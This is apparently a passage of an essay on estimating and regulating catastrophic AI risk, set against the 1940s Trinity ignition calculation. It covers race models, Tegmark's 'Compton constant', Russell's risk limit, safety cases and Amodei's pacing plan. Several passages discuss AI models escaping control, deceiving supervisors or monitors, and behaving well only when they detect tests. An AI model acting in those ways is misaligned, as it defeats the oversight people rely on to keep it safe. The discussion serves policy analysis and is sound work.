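Suppose the leading developer knows that launching now carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that its rival will otherwise launch next month with a 20 per cent chance. Two more years of work would reduce the risk to 1 per cent for either of them. A leader who cared only about human survival would launch now, because 10 per cent is better than 20. Even a perfect risk calculation would not prevent that launch, but an agreement to wait two years would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 1. In a Type-0 case the agreement would achieve nothing, because neither developer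 would see a reason to wait.

The danger of AI is openly acknowledged. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits within hours of each other. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) concludes that the companies do not trust themselves or each other to control AI in an unregulated race. It adds that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release.

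Bostrom's footnote cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of such a race that he published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2016. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. More teams and more hostility between them can make disaster more likely. Better information about who is ahead can also do so, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a clear reason to sacrifice safety for speed. The model is very simple, but it suggests that publishing assessments of new AI systems could increase the risk.

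AI could cause a Type-0 disaster as well as a Type-2a one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives two reasons against stopping development besides the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first. He expects great benefits and believes AI can be built safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A world without rivalry might reach the same judgement and go ahead. If that judgement rested on a flawed safety argument, the resulting disaster would be Type-0. A treaty can give people time to look for such a flaw, but it cannot ensure that they find it.

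### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who worked with Bostrom on the risk from colliders, made the proposal that borrows most directly from Trinity. In May 2025 he and three students recommended that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant". News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, an archived copy of a Guardian article, gives the definition: the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. (The article puts Compton's own figure at one in three million, the same slip that Horgan made.)

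Tegmark's estimate is about 90 per cent, according to PC Gamer. He said it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He wants several companies to calculate the constant by a shared method, because he thinks an agreed figure would create political pressure for safety rules.

The paper behind the proposal studies whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. The researchers had models play games in which one tried to deceive or outwit the other, and estimated how the supervisor's chances of success fell as the gap in ability grew. Using these results to estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence requires assuming that real supervision resembles the games and that developers rely on such supervision. Unlike the exaggerations in LA-602, these assumptions do not all overstate the danger, so Tegmark's 90 per cent could be too high or too low.

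"Constant" is also an odd name for this risk. Nitrogen's cross section does not depend on who builds the bomb, but Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a company can calculate the risk only for a particular system with particular safeguards, and must recalculate it when either changes.

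Amodei offers this as a reason to build AI carefully rather than not at all. But if the risk depends on the builders' choices, it also depends on those of the least careful builder. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him accepting that one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public.

### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million. He made the request in a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, where he also complained that companies admit to risks as high as one in three and can neither justify nor improve those figures.

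Russell compared his limit, one in 100 million per year, with the requirements for nuclear reactors. It is stricter than the usual American benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core, one in 10,000 per year, although designers of newer reactors calculate much lower risks. A stricter limit makes sense because losing control of a superintelligence could be far worse than a meltdown. If it killed all eight billion people, a risk at Russell's limit would mean 80 expected deaths a year. Kent's limit for colliders, one in 10^15, is ten million times stricter than Russell's.

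Reactor engineers estimate the risk of an accident by listing the events that could start one and multiplying the failure rates along each chain. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100, all three fail together about once in ten million years. This works only if the failures are independent and the list is complete, and Three Mile Island showed how easily engineers can miss a combination of failures.

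AI developers have neither a complete list of possible failures nor reliable failure rates. Their safeguards are unlikely to fail independently, because a model clever enough to deceive one monitor might well deceive the next. No company could show today that it met Russell's limit, if only because the chance of an error in its argument would be far above one in 100 million. Russell would regard that as a reason not to build the system yet.

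Calculating the risk also doesn't settle who may accept it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger with family on board would refuse. AI developers have not given the people they put at risk the choice that this driver gives his passengers.

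### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers estimate risk by counting similar past cases, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, and they see no reason to trust a number just because an expert feels it is right.

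A forecaster's record does not help much either, because it is based on events common enough to score. Nobody can tell from it whether a 1 per cent estimate for human extinction should have been one in a million, since extinction can happen only once and nobody would survive to score the forecast. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with excellent records. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

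Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a figure reasonable people can reject is a poor reason. They prefer policies that make sense however likely one thinks extinction is, such as better defences against attacks that AI might assist.

One reply is that governments make this judgement whether or not they put a figure on it, because an official who lets a company train a stronger model is treating the risk as small enough. Russell goes further, arguing that if the estimates are too unreliable for developers to justify a low number, they should not proceed. His argument depends on placing the burden of proof on developers, which is reasonable only where there is a plausible route to disaster. AI developers have themselves described several such routes.

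A calculation can also be useful even if its final number is not. LA-602 identified the nitrogen cross section as the quantity to measure, though it did not produce a probability. Similarly, the 90 per cent figure in Tegmark's work may be less valuable than its demonstration that developers should measure how supervision fails as the gap in ability grows. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to headline probabilities is persuasive, but it has much less force against requiring a company to set out its reasoning so that others can find the weakest step.

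### Safety cases

A safety case does this, because it has to give evidence for each step of the argument. Safety cases became standard on British oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator then had to explain why its own platform was safe, instead of just following a list of rules.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI developer can make. The developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that other trustworthy AI systems judge it safe. LA-602 is an argument from inability. This is the most comfortable kind because it doesn't depend on how anyone behaves. If a bomb can't ignite the atmosphere, even careless owners can't make it do so.

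A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, but only until its models gain that ability. Until GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network, a developer could have cited that network as evidence that its models could not break into a well-defended company without help. Now it has to argue that its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic can defend the wide release of Fable only if those safeguards hold up against people trying to get round them.

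Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, a year after its manufacturer had completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious design flaws, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. An AI company that wants to release a model has at least as strong a motive to find it safe, so its safety case needs an outside reviewer who actively looks for flaws.

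### Capability thresholds

Many AI companies have made a narrower commitment to apply stronger safeguards if a model has one of the dangerous abilities they test for. This follows Kent's advice to agree on the limit before doing the experiment, except that the limit is on what a model can do rather than on the chance of disaster.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests for such thresholds would reveal a step change before it happened.

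He has good reason to doubt this. A test measures a finished model and gives little indication of how much more capable the next one will be, as the sudden success on AISI's network illustrates. Testing is even harder in biology, because no responsible tester will let a model design a new pathogen and then grow it to see whether it works. Testers have to use safer tasks and guess how well the results predict performance on the real one. How easy it is to find a new weapon also depends on biology itself, as researchers discovered when they accidentally made a lethal mousepox.

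A warning that comes after a model is finished is still useful, because the company can lock the model away, whereas nobody could have stopped the atmosphere from burning once it had ignited. But the test must come before anyone steals or uses the model.

### Amodei's plan

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed making much of this compulsory. According to Stanton, companies would have to assess the risk whenever they began training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or started using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would check for dangers involving biology, hacking and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release or a training run through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

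Amodei also proposes that after training a much stronger model, a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. He calls it a "control rod", after the rods that absorb neutrons to limit the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Recursive self-improvement is the AI danger that most resembles Teller's question, because both concern whether a process will sustain itself. It has something like LA-602's ratio, which researchers call r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort doubles. If AI does the research, better software supplies more effort, and progress speeds up when r is above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) puts r at about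 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The plausible values of r therefore lie on both sides of 1, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found their ratio on the safe side of 1 even with extreme assumptions.

The proposed wait might not slow AI development much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". By linear extrapolation from Gould and Bostock's results, gaining even one year would require a wait of about six months after each AI model.

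Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of 14 days, which delays superintelligence by 37 days in the same model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this hardly deserves comment. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new offer to slowing to 85. Even if it took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, six such waits would add only 84 days. The wait is very weak as a slowdown but makes more sense as time for testing, since evaluators could examine a model before it helped to build another.

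On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes their second principle, that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. He notes that they suggest perplexity as a measure of progress, and dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards could be a real limit. But perplexity is a poor way to set the thresholds, since models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability.

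### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but that these would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September he had told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

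The point about costs is fair, but Amodei's rules are for frontier models, so most small models would be exempt if the law defined "frontier" well. That is difficult because training compute is no longer a reliable guide to which models are most capable. Some safety advocates would instead object to exempting small models, since people can download them and remove their safeguards.

Sacks's suspicion about motives is hard to test, because a company that wanted to keep out competitors and a company trapped in a dangerous race would both ask for a law that bound everyone. The plan itself offers mixed evidence. Compulsory audits would burden small firms most, as Sacks says. But the waiting period would restrict the leading companies most, because only they have a much stronger model to set aside, so it would be a poor way to protect them from start-ups.

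Leaving safety to each developer, as Sacks suggested in September, does nothing about the race. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen note that no new law followed. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass.

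### How AI differs from the Trinity test

None of these proposals could reproduce the calculation of the 1940s, because AI companies face a different kind of decision. The physicists faced one event and had no safe way to rehearse it, while an AI company can release a model gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This advantage means a safety argument for AI doesn't have to be complete when release begins. But gradual release doesn't prevent harm inside the company before release, which is why Amodei's assessments would also cover internal use.

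AI trials are also repeated, so people can learn from small failures. But each model differs from the last, and a good record with weaker models may mislead people, as workers at Oppau were misled after setting off 20,000 charges of dynamite without harm. The risk also accumulates. If each frontier model carries an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe after fifty models is about 40 per cent. A yearly limit on risk, like Russell's, accounts for this accumulation better than a limit on each model.

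An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that does so could behave well only during tests. People also change their behavior, as criminals look for ways around safeguards and defenders repair the flaws that models find. A risk estimate for AI can therefore go out of date even if the model does not change, whereas the 1946 calculation needed correcting only for its mistakes.

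Trinity also had a scheduled detonation, and everyone knew that the argument for safety had to be finished before it. AI has no equivalent deadline. A model might become dangerous during training, when its developers use it for their own research, or when someone gives it new tools a year later. Amodei's plan fixes two of these points in law, the start of training and the start of internal use. Neither would cover a person who downloads a model that passed every test and trains it further at home.
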